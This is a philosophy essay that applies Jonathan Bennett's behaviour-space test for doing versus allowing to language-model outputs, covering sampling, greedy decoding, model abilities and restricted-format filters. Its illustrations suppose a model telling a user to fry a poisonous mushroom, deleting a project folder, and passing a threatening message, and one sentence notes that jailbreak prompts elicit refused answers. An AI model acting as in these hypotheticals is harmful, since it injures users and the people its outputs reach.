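# Bennett's test for doing and allowing, applied to the outputs of language models

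## What does Bennett's test say?

Doing and allowing are two ways a person's conduct can bear on an outcome. Someone who holds a swimmer's head under water kills him, while someone who stands on the bank with a life preserver and doesn't throw it lets him drown. Commonsense morality treats the killing as much harder to justify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* opens with euthanasia, the bombing of civilians and the deaths of millions of children from malnutrition and measles, all of which we would judge differently if allowing harm were as bad as doing it.

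The philosopher Jonathan Bennett thought people were comparing the morality of killing and letting die before anyone had said clearly how the two differ. His own test, which he worked on from the 1960s to the 1990s, depends on how many of the ways a person could have moved at the time would have led to the outcome. She did it if only a tiny share of them would have, and she allowed it if nearly all of them would have. Bennett calls the outcome the *upshot*, and it can be anything, such as a death, a felled tree or a deleted file.

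### Three stories about a vehicle

Bennett (1980), in *Morality and Consequences*, introduces the idea with three short stories. In each, a vehicle on ground that slopes down to a cliff top ends up at the bottom of the cliff. The stories differ in the part a man called John plays.

- The vehicle is standing on the slope. John pushes it, and after that nothing can stop it.
- The vehicle is already rolling, and a rock in its path would stop it. John kicks the rock away.
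- The vehicle is already rolling, and a rock lies near its path. John could put the rock in the way and doesn't.

In a later article, *Negation and Abstention* (1993), Bennett names these stories Push, Kick and Stayback. He classes Push and Kick as doings and Stayback as an allowing. In Push and Kick the vehicle smashes because of something John did, and in Stayback it smashes because of something he didn't do.

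Readers tend to balk at Kick, because it is good English to say that John, by kicking the rock away, let the vehicle roll down the slope. Bennett agrees, and concludes that "let" and "allow" are poor guides to the distinction he is after. Other philosophers have given the ordinary usage more weight. Philippa Foot counted removing a barrier as "enabling" harm, which on her view is a way of allowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes accounts that split such cases between doing and allowing, or put them in a third category. Push and Stayback are therefore the agreed cases, which any account has to get right, while a critic can hold the verdict on Kick against Bennett's account.

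### What Bennett wanted from the distinction

Bennett wanted to draw a line between doing and allowing before asking whether it matters morally. In his 1980 lectures he sets four requirements for that line and uses them mainly to show why the ordinary vocabulary is inadequate.

The two classes must not overlap. Killing and letting die do not meet this requirement, because a doctor who unplugs a dying patient's respirator both kills him and lets him die, and people will say that a man killed his houseplant by not watering it.

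The two classes must also be exhaustive, covering every case in which a person's conduct makes her to some degree responsible for the upshot, before anyone considers her excuses. "Letting" is too narrow because nobody "lets" something happen if she had no idea it was liable to happen. "Killing" is also too narrow because a woman who hires an assassin has not herself killed the victim, though the victim is dead because of what she did.

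The terms used to distinguish doing from allowing must have no moral content. Whether a man who didn't water his houseplant killed it seems to depend largely on whether watering it was his job, and a person "omits" only what she ought, on the face of it, to have done. Someone who uses words like "kill" and "omit" to argue that doing harm is worse than allowing it therefore assumes part of the conclusion.

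Finally, the line must be clear, objective and grounded in the nature of things, so that applying it doesn't depend on linguistic intuitions that nobody can explain. People describe unplugging the respirator as letting the patient die because they picture his death as already straining to happen. Bennett found nothing in the objective world that matched this picture. He had a similar complaint about the verb "to cause". On the best-known theories of causation, if a door slams because nobody grabbed it, the failure to grab it can easily count as a cause, and in that case "cause" doesn't distinguish doing from allowing.

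A distinction this thin has some odd consequences. In *Positive and Negative Relevance*, Bennett (1983) describes a woman who dies in a fire and would have lived if someone had telephoned at midnight and woken her. He accepts that everyone who could have dialled her number allowed her death, in the thin sense, and that each of us therefore allows millions of things. He excuses the non-callers because they had no reason to suspect that a call would save her, but he keeps their ignorance out of the definition of allowing so that we can compare how ignorance excuses a person who did something with how it excuses a person who allowed it.

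### The analysis, step by step

Bennett's central contrast is between *positive* and *negative* facts, not positive and negative acts. In Stayback, the negative fact that matters is that John does not interpose the rock. Bennett thinks the notion of a negative act is dispensable. While John fails to interpose the rock, he is doing something else, perhaps smiling or making a daisy chain. Many negative descriptions fit this behaviour (he isn't resigning his job, he isn't standing on his head), but the same is true of all behaviour. Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian, defined negative acts as those that consist in keeping at rest, and gave not paying a debt as an example, although a man can default on a debt while running for a train.

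The adjectives "positive" and "negative" don't describe sentences either. Bennett invents the verb "to pormit" to show this. John pormits a vehicle with a rock if he does not put the rock in its path, so we can report Stayback without using the word "not". A distinction that changed whenever someone coined a word would be worthless, so Bennett needs an account of negative facts that doesn't depend on the word "not".

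Countless facts are true of John at any moment, so Bennett also needs to know which one to look at. He calls this the *relevant fact*, and his 1993 article defines it most exactly. Suppose we want a full explanation of the smash in terms of how things stood at the last moment when John could usefully have acted. Let *E* be everything in John's surroundings that the explanation needs: the slope, the rolling vehicle and the cliff. The relevant fact is the weakest (least informative) fact *A* about John's conduct that, together with *E*, guarantees the smash.

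In Stayback, the fact that John smiled is too weak to explain the smash, because he could have smiled and also shoved the rock across. The fact that he turned and walked away guarantees the smash, but it carries more information than the explanation needs. The fact that he did not interpose the rock is just strong enough. In Push, the vehicle is standing on a slope, and no negative fact about John is enough to explain why it goes over the edge. That requires the fact that he pushed it hard enough to start it moving.

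To explain what makes a fact negative, Bennett develops an idea he finds in Kant and A. J. Ayer, that a negative statement gives very little information. If we learn that someone did not go to Sri Lanka, we learn almost nothing about where he went. Bennett draws a square, the *behaviour space*, in which each point stands for one absolutely specific way John could move at the time, including keeping still. Any statement about how John moves corresponds to the region containing all the movements that would make it true. A statement is negative if its region covers nearly the whole square, and positive if its region is a tiny part of it.

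A line across the square separates the movements that lead to the upshot from those that don't. In Push, the side that leads to the smash is tiny, and in Stayback it is almost the whole square. Bennett argues informally for the claim about Stayback. A few dozen fairly specific kinds of movement would get the rock into the vehicle's path. Each has many "echoes", which are very similar movements that miss, such as the same kick aimed slightly wrong. All the movements that look nothing like an attempt to shift a rock also lead to the smash. Turning this into a proper comparison of sizes is harder than it looks, and Bennett thought his way of measuring was the part of his account most likely to be wrong.

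### Why the two wordings agree

We can now word the test in terms of whether the relevant fact is positive or negative, or in terms of what share of the person's options would have led to the upshot. The two wordings give the same result because of the word "weakest".

Write *M* for the whole behaviour space and *D* for the part of it that ends in destruction. Bennett assumes determinism to keep things simple, so every movement falls either inside *D* or outside it. A statement about John's conduct picks out some part *A* of *M*. Given the surroundings, the statement guarantees the smash exactly when every movement in *A* ends in a smash, which is to say when *A* lies wholly inside *D*. The less a statement says, the larger the part it picks out. So the weakest statement that still guarantees the smash picks out the largest region that fits inside *D*, and that region is *D* itself. The relevant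 fact is simply that John moved in one of the ways that make up *D*, and so:

- the relevant fact is negative (allowing) when size(*D*) / size(*M*) is close to 1;
- the relevant fact is positive (doing) when size(*D*) / size(*M*) is close to 0.

Suppose we divide the square for Stayback into 1,000 equal cells, of which 996 end in a smash and four in a rescue. "John walks away" covers perhaps 30 cells, all of them among the 996, so it explains the smash but isn't the weakest statement that does. "John smiles" covers 200 cells, one of which ends in a rescue, so it doesn't guarantee the smash. "John does not interpose the rock" covers exactly the 996 cells that end in a smash, so it is the weakest statement that explains it.

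Bennett's test can give an implausible answer when someone else is ready to bring about the same upshot. The best-known case is Frances Howard-Snyder's, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An assassin, Sassan, shoots Victor dead. A second assassin, Baxter, was ready to shoot Victor if Sassan hesitated, and Sassan could have saved Victor only by turning his gun on Baxter. Nearly everything Sassan could have done would have ended with Victor dead, so Bennett's test counts this as allowing, even though Sassan pulled the trigger. Bennett replied that the relevant upshot is Victor's dying *at that moment*, and that most of Sassan's other options would have delayed his death. Howard-Snyder then changed the story so that Baxter's bullet would have killed Victor at exactly the same time. I find it hard to see how Bennett's reply could work against this version.

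Fiona Woollard's *Most Ways I could Move* instead relies on our intuitive ability to pick out the relevant fact. We say that the vehicle smashed because Agent pushed it, even if someone else would have pushed it had he not. Woollard then asks how many of Agent's possible movements would have made *that* fact true. On this version, Sassan's shot counts as a doing. But the two wordings no longer have to coincide, and the test now depends partly on an unexplained intuition, which is in tension with Bennett's fourth requirement.

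### "Nearly all" and "most"

In the 1993 article, Bennett says that a positive statement and its negative counterpart divide the space of possible movements "extremely unevenly", and that his question has no answer if neither region is much larger than the other. Later summaries tend to omit the requirement that one region be much larger. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person's relevance to an upshot is positive if most of the ways she could have behaved would not have led to it, and "otherwise" it is negative. Woollard also writes of "most possible movements". Pruss (2020), in *Bennett's positive and negative instrumentality*, reduces the test to which of the two regions has the greater volume.

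The two wordings give different results when about half of a person's possible movements would lead to the outcome. Suppose an alarm sounds if a woman leans at all to her left and stays quiet if she leans to her right, and half of her possible movements fall on each side. If she leans left, she allows the alarm to sound on the encyclopedia's wording, because it is not true that most of her options would have kept it quiet, but Bennett's wording gives no verdict.

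Pruss's own example depends on the same point. Let *M* be the greatest speed at which he can move, and consider moving at more than half of *M*. If we treat his possible velocities as a solid ball, the slow ones form a smaller ball with half the radius and therefore an eighth of the volume. The fast ones fill the other seven-eighths, so "he moves at more than half his top speed" counts as negative. That is a strange way to classify sprinting, and it is a fair objection to the "greater volume" version. The objection is weaker against Bennett, since seven-eighths is a majority but hardly "nearly the whole" of the space.

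In 1980 Bennett wanted the two classes to be exhaustive, but his test gives no verdict on some cases. He seems to have noticed this, or at least to have lowered his claim. In his 1983 article he says only that the analysis sorts "most relevances" into positive and negative. He never says where "extremely uneven" begins, whether at 90 per cent or at 99.99.

### From 1966 to *The Act Itself*

Bennett's work on doing and allowing began in about 1963, when Elizabeth Anscombe irritated him at a small conference in Oxford. She defended moral principles that hold whatever the consequences, and dismissed as absurd the complaint that it is hard to separate an action from its consequences. In *Looking Back Over 45 Years of Work*, Bennett recalls that this set off a train of thought that lasted, on and off, for more than thirty years.

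The test first appeared in Bennett's 1966 paper *Whatever the Consequences*, which discusses a woman in labour who will die unless an obstetrician crushes the head of her unborn child. Bennett's opponents held that operating would be killing, while not operating would only let the woman die. To explain that difference, Bennett considers a man called Joe and a dead calf. Joe killed the calf if "relatively few" of his other possible movements would have ended in its death, and he let it die if "almost all" of them would have. It would be too strict to say that Joe killed the calf only if it would have survived had he moved in *any* other way, because a man who cuts a calf's throat has killed it even if he could have shot it instead. It would be too loose to require only that *some* other movement would have left the calf alive, because that is also true of a man who stands by while the calf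 dies.

Bennett first worded the test in terms of shares. He added the account of relevant facts, which explained why the shares should matter, in the Tanner Lectures he gave at Brasenose College, Oxford, in May 1980. His 1966 paper used the terms killing and letting die, and the lectures used positive and negative "instrumentality". By 1983 he had come to regret that word and replaced it with "relevance", and in a 1993 article he wrote of making and allowing. In that article he also compared his test with a rival from Alan Donagan, who asked what would have happened if the person had not exercised her agency at all. Bennett concluded that the two accounts somehow share the truth.

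The last version is in Bennett's book *The Act Itself* (1995), which he ranked above the others. The abstract of its chapter *Positive/Negative* describes a negative fact as a highly general or uninformative one, corresponding to almost the whole space of ways a person could move. It also mentions his answer to critics who think that keeping still deserves special treatment. In all these versions, Bennett held that the distinction, once seen clearly, has no moral weight of its own.

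### Putting a language model in the square

No published work seems to apply Bennett's test to language models. The Stanford entry ends with a few lines on machine agents such as self-driving cars, but the work it mentions there is about victims' rights, the agent's point of view, and the position of designers and users. The mapping below and its cases and numbers are therefore new constructions with no source.

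A language model produces text in small steps. Its developers fix a list of *tokens* in advance, which are words, fragments of words and other symbols, usually tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token on the list. The software that runs the model then draws one token at random in line with those probabilities (engineers call this *sampling*), adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. After "The vehicle rolled over the", the token "cliff" might have a probability of 0.5, "edge" 0.3 and "sandwich" something like one in a million. The probability of a whole string of tokens is the product of the probabilities at each step:

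P(x₁, …, xₙ | prompt) = P(x₁ | prompt) × P(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | prompt, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Operators can adjust how the software draws a token. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities, and at temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token. Other settings remove the least probable tokens before the draw.

One token on the list marks the end of the model's turn. When the software draws that token, it stops and waits for the user. If this happens at the first step, the reply is empty, which is what *silence* means for a model. If it never happens, the text continues until it reaches a length limit.

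Developers can also connect a model to other software. They describe the available tools in the text the model receives, and the model can then produce a *tool call*, a string in a set format that names a tool and gives the details of the request. The surrounding software recognises the format, carries out the request and adds the result to the text. Until the software acts on it, a tool call is a string of tokens like any other, and a call that deletes a file differs from a sentence about deleting a file only in what the software does next.

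Here is how the parts of the test carry over.

| Bennett's test | A person | A language model |
|---|---|---|
| The square | Every way she could move at the time (behaviour space) | Every token sequence, tool calls included, that it could produce at that point (*output space*) |
| A point in the square | One absolutely specific movement | One exact sequence of tokens |
| The null option | Keeping still | Ending the turn at once |
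| The surroundings, *E* | The slope, the rock, the cliff | The prompt, the connected tools, the people and programs that receive the output |
| The relevant fact | The weakest fact about her movement that completes the explanation | The weakest fact about its output that completes the explanation |
| Doing | A tiny share of movements leads to the upshot | A tiny share of outputs leads to the upshot |
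| Allowing | Nearly all movements lead to it | Nearly all outputs lead to it |

The biggest change is in the top row. Bennett built the square out of bodily movements, and in 1980 he thought this left out nothing that mattered. By 1993 he had conceded that it left out behaviour that consists in directing one's thoughts rather than moving. A model has no body, so token sequences are the obvious replacement for movements, because a model affects the world outside it only through them.

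Other parts of the test need less change. Bennett kept knowledge and intention out of his definitions, so we can apply them without deciding whether a model has beliefs. The test can also apply when harm reaches its victim through a human reader, as most harm from text does. The woman who hires an assassin is positively relevant to the death, and an output that leads a reader to do damage can be positively relevant to the damage in the same way.

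Sampling doesn't conflict with Bennett's assumption of determinism, because that assumption concerns the step from conduct to upshot. In his example, it concerns whether the vehicle would smash if the person moved in a certain way. Sampling determines which output the model produces, but not what each output would lead to. The uncertainty that matters is whether a reader will act on the output. Bennett allowed for this, since on his view a person can be relevant to an upshot by changing its probability less drastically than from 0 to 1.

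The vehicle stories translate fairly directly to a model with access to a company's file server. In the counterpart of Push, a project folder is safe and the model produces a call that deletes it. In the counterpart of Stayback, a clean-up program is about to delete the folder, and the model has a tool that would cancel the program but produces something else. In the counterpart of Kick, the folder has a lock that would stop the clean-up program, and the model produces a call that removes the lock. If the model's square is at all like John's, the deletion and the unlocking are doings and the failure to cancel is an allowing. Whether it is depends on which strings of tokens belong in the square.

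## Which outputs could the model have produced?

The widest candidate for the square is every string of tokens up to some length. Suppose a model has a list of 200,000 ordinary tokens (an assumption, chosen as a round number) and writes a reply of exactly 100 of them, about a paragraph of English. Any of the 200,000 can stand in the first position, any of them in the second, and so on. The number of possible replies is therefore

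200,000¹⁰⁰ = 2¹⁰⁰ × 10⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁵³⁰

Almost all of these replies are gibberish. The length of the token list matters less than one might expect. A list of 50,000 tokens would still allow about 10⁴⁷⁰ replies, and 200,000 tokens with 1,000 positions would allow about 10⁵³⁰¹.

A reply can also stop early. With N = 200,000 tokens, not counting the end marker, there are N¹⁰⁰ replies of full length, N⁹⁹ that are one token shorter, and so on down to the single empty reply. Each step down divides the number by N, so full-length replies make up almost exactly 1 − 1/N of the total, or 99.9995 per cent. The empty reply, which corresponds to keeping still, is one string in 10⁵³⁰. If every string counts equally, which is a further question, "nearly all outputs" means in practice nearly all strings of gibberish that run to the length limit.

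A model's possible outputs are in one respect easier to handle than the movements Bennett considered, because we can count them. Each output consists of separate tokens, up to a limit. In 1980 Bennett thought it was no use counting a person's options, because infinitely many movements lie on each side of the line. By 1995, as Woollard reports, he had come to think the number was finite, since a person has finitely many neurons and each can be in only finitely many relevantly different states. Woollard replies that pushing a vehicle takes time, so how someone moves depends on what her neurons do over a whole interval. Unless time itself is granular, there are infinitely many ways her neurons could behave over that interval.

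### What Bennett needs from "could"

Bennett needs the word "could" because a person is not relevant to an upshot if nothing they could have done would have made a difference to it. In Bennett's example, a gate at a railway crossing is open. The Emperor of Japan didn't open it and couldn't have closed it, so he neither made it be open nor allowed it to be. If every movement available to someone leads to the upshot, or none does, the square has no dividing line.

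On Woollard's account of *The Act Itself*, Bennett holds fixed everything that affects how a person moves apart from the events in her brain. Wind, gravity and the temperature of her blood, for example, are outside her voluntary control. He lets the brain events vary among those that could have occurred, and the square contains all the movements that result.

For a language model, "could have produced" has at least four readings. The square might contain:

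- every string to which the model gives a probability above zero;
- every string that the operator's sampling rules leave in play;
- the one string that comes out when the software always takes the likeliest token;
- every string that the model has the ability to produce.

An example shows how they differ. A user describes a poisonous mushroom she has picked and asks whether it is safe to eat. The reply begins "Yes" and tells her to fry it. She eats it and falls ill. For the first token, the model had given "Yes" a probability of 0.55, "Sure" 0.25, "It" 0.15 and "No" 0.03, with 0.02 left for everything else. In this example, she eats the mushroom only if the reply encourages her to, so she would have stayed well if the reply had been gibberish or empty.

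### Strings with a probability above zero

Softmax, the function that usually turns a model's scores into probabilities, gives every token a probability above zero, ignoring rounding. If the model could have produced any string with a probability above zero, all 10⁵³⁰ strings are in the square. Only a tiny share of them would persuade anyone to eat a mushroom, so by Bennett's test the model's part in the poisoning is a doing, which seems right.

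An obvious objection is that this reading is too generous. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its prompt and picks every token at random, with equal probability. UNIFORM therefore has some chance of giving any answer that a real model gives. Yet they think very few claims about what UNIFORM can do are true. For example, it cannot add, although it will sometimes print a correct sum.

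UNIFORM cannot add, which shows that a chance of producing a string is not a skill. But Bennett's definition doesn't mention skill, so his test doesn't seem to need "could" in that sense. Suppose a reservoir will flood a village unless the model enters an eight-digit code that nobody has given it. The right digits are among its possible outputs, so on the above-zero reading it could have entered them, and it allowed the flood. Bennett's test treats people the same way, unfair as that may sound. A watchman at the keypad who didn't know the code could still have pressed the right eight keys, in the sense that his finger could have made those movements. On Bennett's view his ignorance, like that of everyone who could have telephoned the woman in the burning house, excuses him but doesn't reduce the number of ways he could have moved.

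### Strings that survive the sampling rules

Many operators limit which strings a model can produce. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) describes the usual rules. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most probable tokens at each step. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a chosen threshold. With *k* set at 50 and 100 positions to fill, about 10¹⁷⁰ strings remain possible, or one in 10³⁶⁰ of the full-length strings we began with.

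Suppose the operator of the mushroom model uses nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9. "Yes" and "Sure" have a combined probability of 0.80, and "It" brings the total to 0.95, so the software discards "No" and everything less likely. Suppose every remaining reply recommends the mushroom. Then the whole square leads to the poisoning, with no dividing line. Under Bennett's test, the model's conduct is as irrelevant to the woman's illness as the Emperor of Japan's is to the gate, even though the model told her to eat a poisonous mushroom. If one remaining reply in a thousand had warned her, the model would have allowed the poisoning. Raising the threshold to 0.96 would bring back "No" and many replies that warn her.

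These verdicts are backwards, because the more strongly a model leans towards harmful answers, the fewer harmless ones remain after the cut, and the closer its harmful answers come to counting as allowings. On Bennett's test, a man's habitual cruelty doesn't bring his harmful acts closer to allowings, because Bennett's square contains all the ways the man could move, including all the kind ones he is very unlikely to choose.

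There is still a case for counting only the strings that survive the sampling rules. The discarded strings have no chance of appearing, just as a man tied to a chair has no chance of pulling a swimmer out of the water. Whether to exclude them may depend on what we are classifying. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with the function that turns a list of tokens into scores, and treat sampling rules and content filters as background conditions. They think this is largely a matter of convention, and add that if evaluators hold some feature fixed in every test, it makes sense to count it as part of the model. So someone assessing a finished product whose sampling rules never change could reasonably count those rules as part of the product, while someone assessing the model alone would treat them as background conditions.

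### The single likeliest string

With greedy decoding (temperature zero), a language model can produce only one string for a given prompt. Bennett's test divides an agent's options into those that would lead to an outcome and those that would not. If the model's only option is that one string, there is nothing to divide, so by this test the model never does or allows anything.

Raising the temperature even slightly above zero overturns this result. A temperature of T raises the ratio between two tokens' probabilities to the power 1/T, so at a temperature of 0.01, "No" is (0.03/0.55)¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻¹²⁷, times as likely as "Yes". Nobody would notice the difference between this setting and zero in a lifetime of testing. Yet every string has a probability above zero, so someone who treats greedy decoding as leaving no alternatives would have to say that this adjustment turns an irrelevant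 model into one that poisons people.

The problem also arises above temperature zero. Sampling software commonly gets its random numbers from a formula that starts with a number called a seed. The prompt, settings and seed together determine the output, apart from small hardware variations. If greedy decoding removes a model's alternatives, then a fixed seed removes them too. The same reasoning would apply to people if determinism is true, because a person's brain and surroundings would then determine how they move. Everyone's square would shrink to a single point, and nobody would do or allow anything by Bennett's test.

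Bennett's way of filling the square seems to avoid this. He counted all the states a person's neurons can be in, not only the one that the previous moment led to. We can treat a model the same way by holding the prompt, the tools and the sampling rule fixed and letting the scores vary. Almost any token would rank first under some set of scores, so even greedy decoding could produce almost any string. Top-k and nucleus sampling no longer shrink the square either, because different scores would have let different tokens through. The resulting square is close to the one the above-zero reading gave, but the alternatives are in it because the model's internal state could have been different, not because of random draws.

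One might object that a model with different scores would be a different model. Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its architecture and parameters (the numbers fixed in training), which determine the scores for a given prompt. So to vary the scores, we have to imagine something interfering with the computation partway through. Researchers do interfere with models' internal states, so the idea makes sense, but it is more artificial than imagining that a woman had decided to turn left. For someone who rejects this idea, the above-zero reading is the next best choice, but it still leaves greedy decoding as a gap in the test.

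### Strings the model has the ability to produce

On Harding and Sharadin's "conditional analysis" of model abilities, a model can do something if, roughly, it would reliably succeed if it tried. More precisely, there must be some set of background conditions in which, across a range of test questions, the model's output succeeds if the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at the task.

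A model can try to do something, in the sense used here, without having a will. One proposed test is to change the prompt and see whether the output changes. Suppose a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" We can change 23 to 24, which affects the sum, and then change "+" to "plus", which doesn't. If only the first change alters the answer, the model was trying to add. If the user had told the model to output 57 whatever she asked, changing 23 to 24 would make no difference. The model would not have been trying to add, and its correct answer would have been a coincidence.

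The analysis handles UNIFORM well, and it also separates what a model can do from what it usually does. Harding and Sharadin point out that "jailbreak" prompts can get models trained to be harmless to answer questions they would normally refuse. Such a prompt changes how we elicit the ability without changing the ability itself. So if the mushroom model identifies the species correctly when asked to reason step by step, it already had that ability when it said "Yes". A warning based on that identification was therefore among its options, which is a better result than the nucleus rule gave.

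The analysis is harder to use for deciding which strings belong in Bennett's square. Harding and Sharadin are mainly interested in general abilities, the kind we mean when we say that Jian can hit a home run. Bennett asks what someone could have done at a particular moment, which is closer to asking whether Jian can hit a home run on the next pitch. Harding and Sharadin also explain how to narrow an ability claim to the setting in which people will use the model, which brings their analysis closer to Bennett's question.

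A worse difficulty is that abilities depend on how a task is described, but the points in the square are strings. Suppose the reservoir code is 40718263. If someone puts those digits in the prompt and asks for them back, a competent model will reliably copy them, so it has the ability to output 40718263. It does not have the ability to enter the correct code, because without help it would succeed about once in a hundred million attempts. But here entering the correct code *is* outputting 40718263. Whether the model has the ability to produce this string therefore depends on how we describe the string, and Bennett invented "pormit" to show that his distinction must not depend on descriptions.

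We could describe every output the same way, either as a string or as a task. If we describe outputs as strings, a model that can copy short strings can produce nearly any short string, so the square stays about as full as before. If we describe them as tasks, the code is excluded, but only because the model doesn't know it, and Bennett wanted to consider ignorance later, as an excuse.

In practice this choice rarely turns a doing into an allowing. Outputs that would save the village are a tiny share of those the model could have produced, on any generous reading of "could". The model allows the flood if we count those outputs and is irrelevant to it if we don't, but either way we shouldn't blame the model for failing to guess a code. It seems better to use the full output space to classify the model's conduct, and to consider its abilities when asking whether it has an excuse.

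### If sampling is not choosing

Someone may accept all this and still doubt that a language model has options in any sense that matters. Joseph Keshet, an engineer at the Technion, argues that these systems are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility. On his view, a responsible agent must be able to commit itself to what it does. He thinks language models lack two things this requires, which are what he calls *intrinsic intentionality* (having thoughts that are about something for the thinker herself) and the capacity to regard one's actions as one's own.

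Keshet compares a person who thinks there is a dog in the yard with a thermometer that shows 22°C. If there is no dog, the person is mistaken, but a thermometer with a wrong reading is faulty rather than mistaken, because the reading is about the temperature only for the people who use it. He thinks models are like the thermometer. He argues that random sampling doesn't change this, because it makes the output unpredictable without making the model its author. He argues the same about models that write out intermediate steps or compare several candidate answers, because they select by likelihood, consistency or some external score and do not recognise a reason as a reason.

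Keshet is right that randomness doesn't create authorship, and we have already seen that random draws are not what fills Bennett's square. His claim that models don't respond to reasons is weaker. A model that passes Harding and Sharadin's addition test changes its answer when the numbers change and keeps it when only the wording changes. Keshet would call this statistical correlation, but he offers no test to distinguish it from recognising a reason. He also says that developers use sampling only after training. That is out of date for models trained partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model samples answers and its parameters are adjusted using a score for each one. This correction doesn't refute his main argument, which rests on older claims by the philosopher John Searle and the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad that manipulating symbols is not enough for meaning.

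If Keshet is right and a model is never responsible for anything, its outputs fall outside the cases of responsibility that Bennett set out to divide. But his test involves neither commitment nor meaning, so we can still apply it to "Yes, fry it in butter" and distinguish a reply that set the poisoning in motion from one that merely failed to prevent it.

We could no longer treat the answer as the first step in blaming the model. Keshet gives the example of someone causing harm during an epileptic seizure. Suppose her arm knocks over a lamp. Very few movements of that arm would have hit the lamp, so the fact that it did is informative in Bennett's sense, but we don't hold it against her. If Keshet is right, we shouldn't hold anything a model produces against it either, even when the output is informative in the same sense.

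The people and institutions that design, deploy and use the system would then be responsible, as he says. Bennett's test applies to them in the ordinary way, because they have bodies and can move. The operator who set the nucleus threshold to 0.9 removed the warnings about mushrooms by typing one of the relatively few things that would have done so. If she had inherited that setting and never changed it, almost anything else she could have done that day would also have left it in place.

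### When there are only a few options

So far the square has been enormous, and the tiny share of outputs that count as doings has been easy to find. But some people and some models have very few options. Woollard mentions an almost completely paralysed man who can only leave his finger where it is, press it down, or press it further down. Either press sets off a button that calls the nurse. Because two of his three options lead to the nurse being called, Bennett seems to have to say that the man calls her by omission. This is plainly wrong, since pressing a button to call a nurse is a very clear case of doing something.

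The test doesn't classify this case under Bennett's stricter wording, because two thirds is not "nearly all". That is a smaller failure, but the test still doesn't identify an obvious case of doing.

Woollard replies in a footnote that we can avoid the problem by attending properly to what makes a movement "possible", and refers to her doctoral thesis for the details. We might try this in at least two ways. We could count movements more finely, since a finger has more than three positions. But if the button responds after one millimetre and the finger can travel ten, nine tenths of the finger's range calls the nurse, and a more sensitive button would raise that share. Or we could count the movements the man could make if he were not paralysed. Pressing the button is then a tiny share of them, so calling the nurse is a doing. But an unparalysed man could also get up and close the window, so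 the paralysed man would now count as allowing the room to get cold, which is the kind of result Bennett excluded the Emperor of Japan to avoid.

Operators often restrict which outputs a language model can produce. To get a label or a completed form, an operator can have the sampling software discard, at each step, every token that doesn't fit the format. Suppose a model that screens messages can answer only "allow" or "block". It answers "allow" to a threatening message, which then reaches the person it threatens. Only one of the two possible outputs leads to this upshot. Bennett's test gives no verdict when the options split evenly, but under the Stanford Encyclopedia's "most" wording, the model allowed the delivery.

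Now suppose the operator adds two more labels, "allow once" and "allow with warning", both of which also deliver the message. The share of possible answers that let the message through rises from one half to three quarters, although the filter has no new power over what happens to the message. We could get any verdict we like by adding more labels.

| Labels the filter may use | Share that deliver the message | "Most" wording | Bennett's wording |
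|---|---|---|---|
| "allow", "block" | 1/2 | Allowing | No verdict |
| Three kinds of "allow", one "block" | 3/4 | Allowing | No verdict |
| 999 kinds of "allow", one "block" | 999/1,000 | Allowing | Allowing |
| One "allow", 999 kinds of "block" | 1/1,000 | Doing | Doing |

Free text makes Bennett's test even more sensitive to the design of the form. Suppose the form requires a reason of up to 100 tokens for every "block" and no reason for an "allow". The model could then block a message in about 10⁵³⁰ ways and let it through in only one, so answering "allow" counts as a doing by an enormous margin. If the form requires a reason for both answers, the share of possible outputs that block the message returns to one half.

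Bennett noticed in 1980 that facts corresponding to a single movement, or to a finite number of movements, were a special case, and he set them aside as "of no interest to moral philosophy". That was reasonable for human bodies, but a filter that determines whether threats reach people seems a fair subject for moral philosophy, even though each of its answers is a single string.

Treating labels with the same effect as one option would break the test in other cases, though it would keep the share at one half however many labels the operator added, since every kind of "allow" would count once. In Stayback, the test works only because it counts movements such as walking away and making a daisy chain separately. If we merged all the movements that leave the vehicle rolling because they have the same effect on it, John would have two options, one of which saves the vehicle.

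We could instead count all the strings that would have been available to the model if the operator had not restricted the format, and ask what the surrounding software would do with them. If the software holds every message unless it receives a clear "allow", nearly all strings stop the threat from reaching its target, so answering "allow" is a doing. If it delivers every message unless it receives a clear "block", nearly all strings let the threat through, so answering "allow" is an allowing. These verdicts are sensible, and adding labels hardly affects them. But they depend on counting strings that the filter's software would never have let out, which is like counting the steps the paralysed man would take if he could walk.

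## What does "most outputs" mean?

Bennett's test compares the sizes of two parts of the square. When one part contains another, we can tell which is larger without measuring them. For example, "John walks north" takes up less room than "John walks", because every way of walking north is also a way of walking. But the two sides of Bennett's line don't overlap, so neither contains the other. To say that one is far larger, we need a *measure*, a rule for how much room each part of the square takes up. Woollard thinks Bennett's account would not make sense without one.

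Woollard (2013) notes in *If This Is My Body* that the comparison works for anything, not just bodies, provided we can make sense of "most ways that X could be". If X is a model's output, we have to decide what "most" means for strings of tokens.

### Near-misses

Bennett treats two descriptions of movement as covering equal shares of the possible movements if they are equally specific, instead of counting the movements that fit each one. In his 1980 lectures, one description has an object drifting north-east at 5 miles an hour and another has it drifting south-west at 7, with the same margins for direction and speed. This wouldn't work for colours, because nobody can say whether "shocking pink" is as specific as "royal blue". He thought movement was different because we have objective measures for space and time.

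This rule lets Bennett use the "echoes" in Stayback to compare sizes. He pairs each kind of rescue with one equally specific near-miss, and the near-misses don't overlap, so together they take up as much room as the rescues. Since the near-misses fill only a small part of the side that leads to the smash, Bennett can say that the rescues take up a tiny share of the square without giving a number. He admits that some descriptions can't be compared, such as a precise account of the path of someone's right hand and a vague account of how her whole body moves, but he thinks his argument doesn't need those comparisons.

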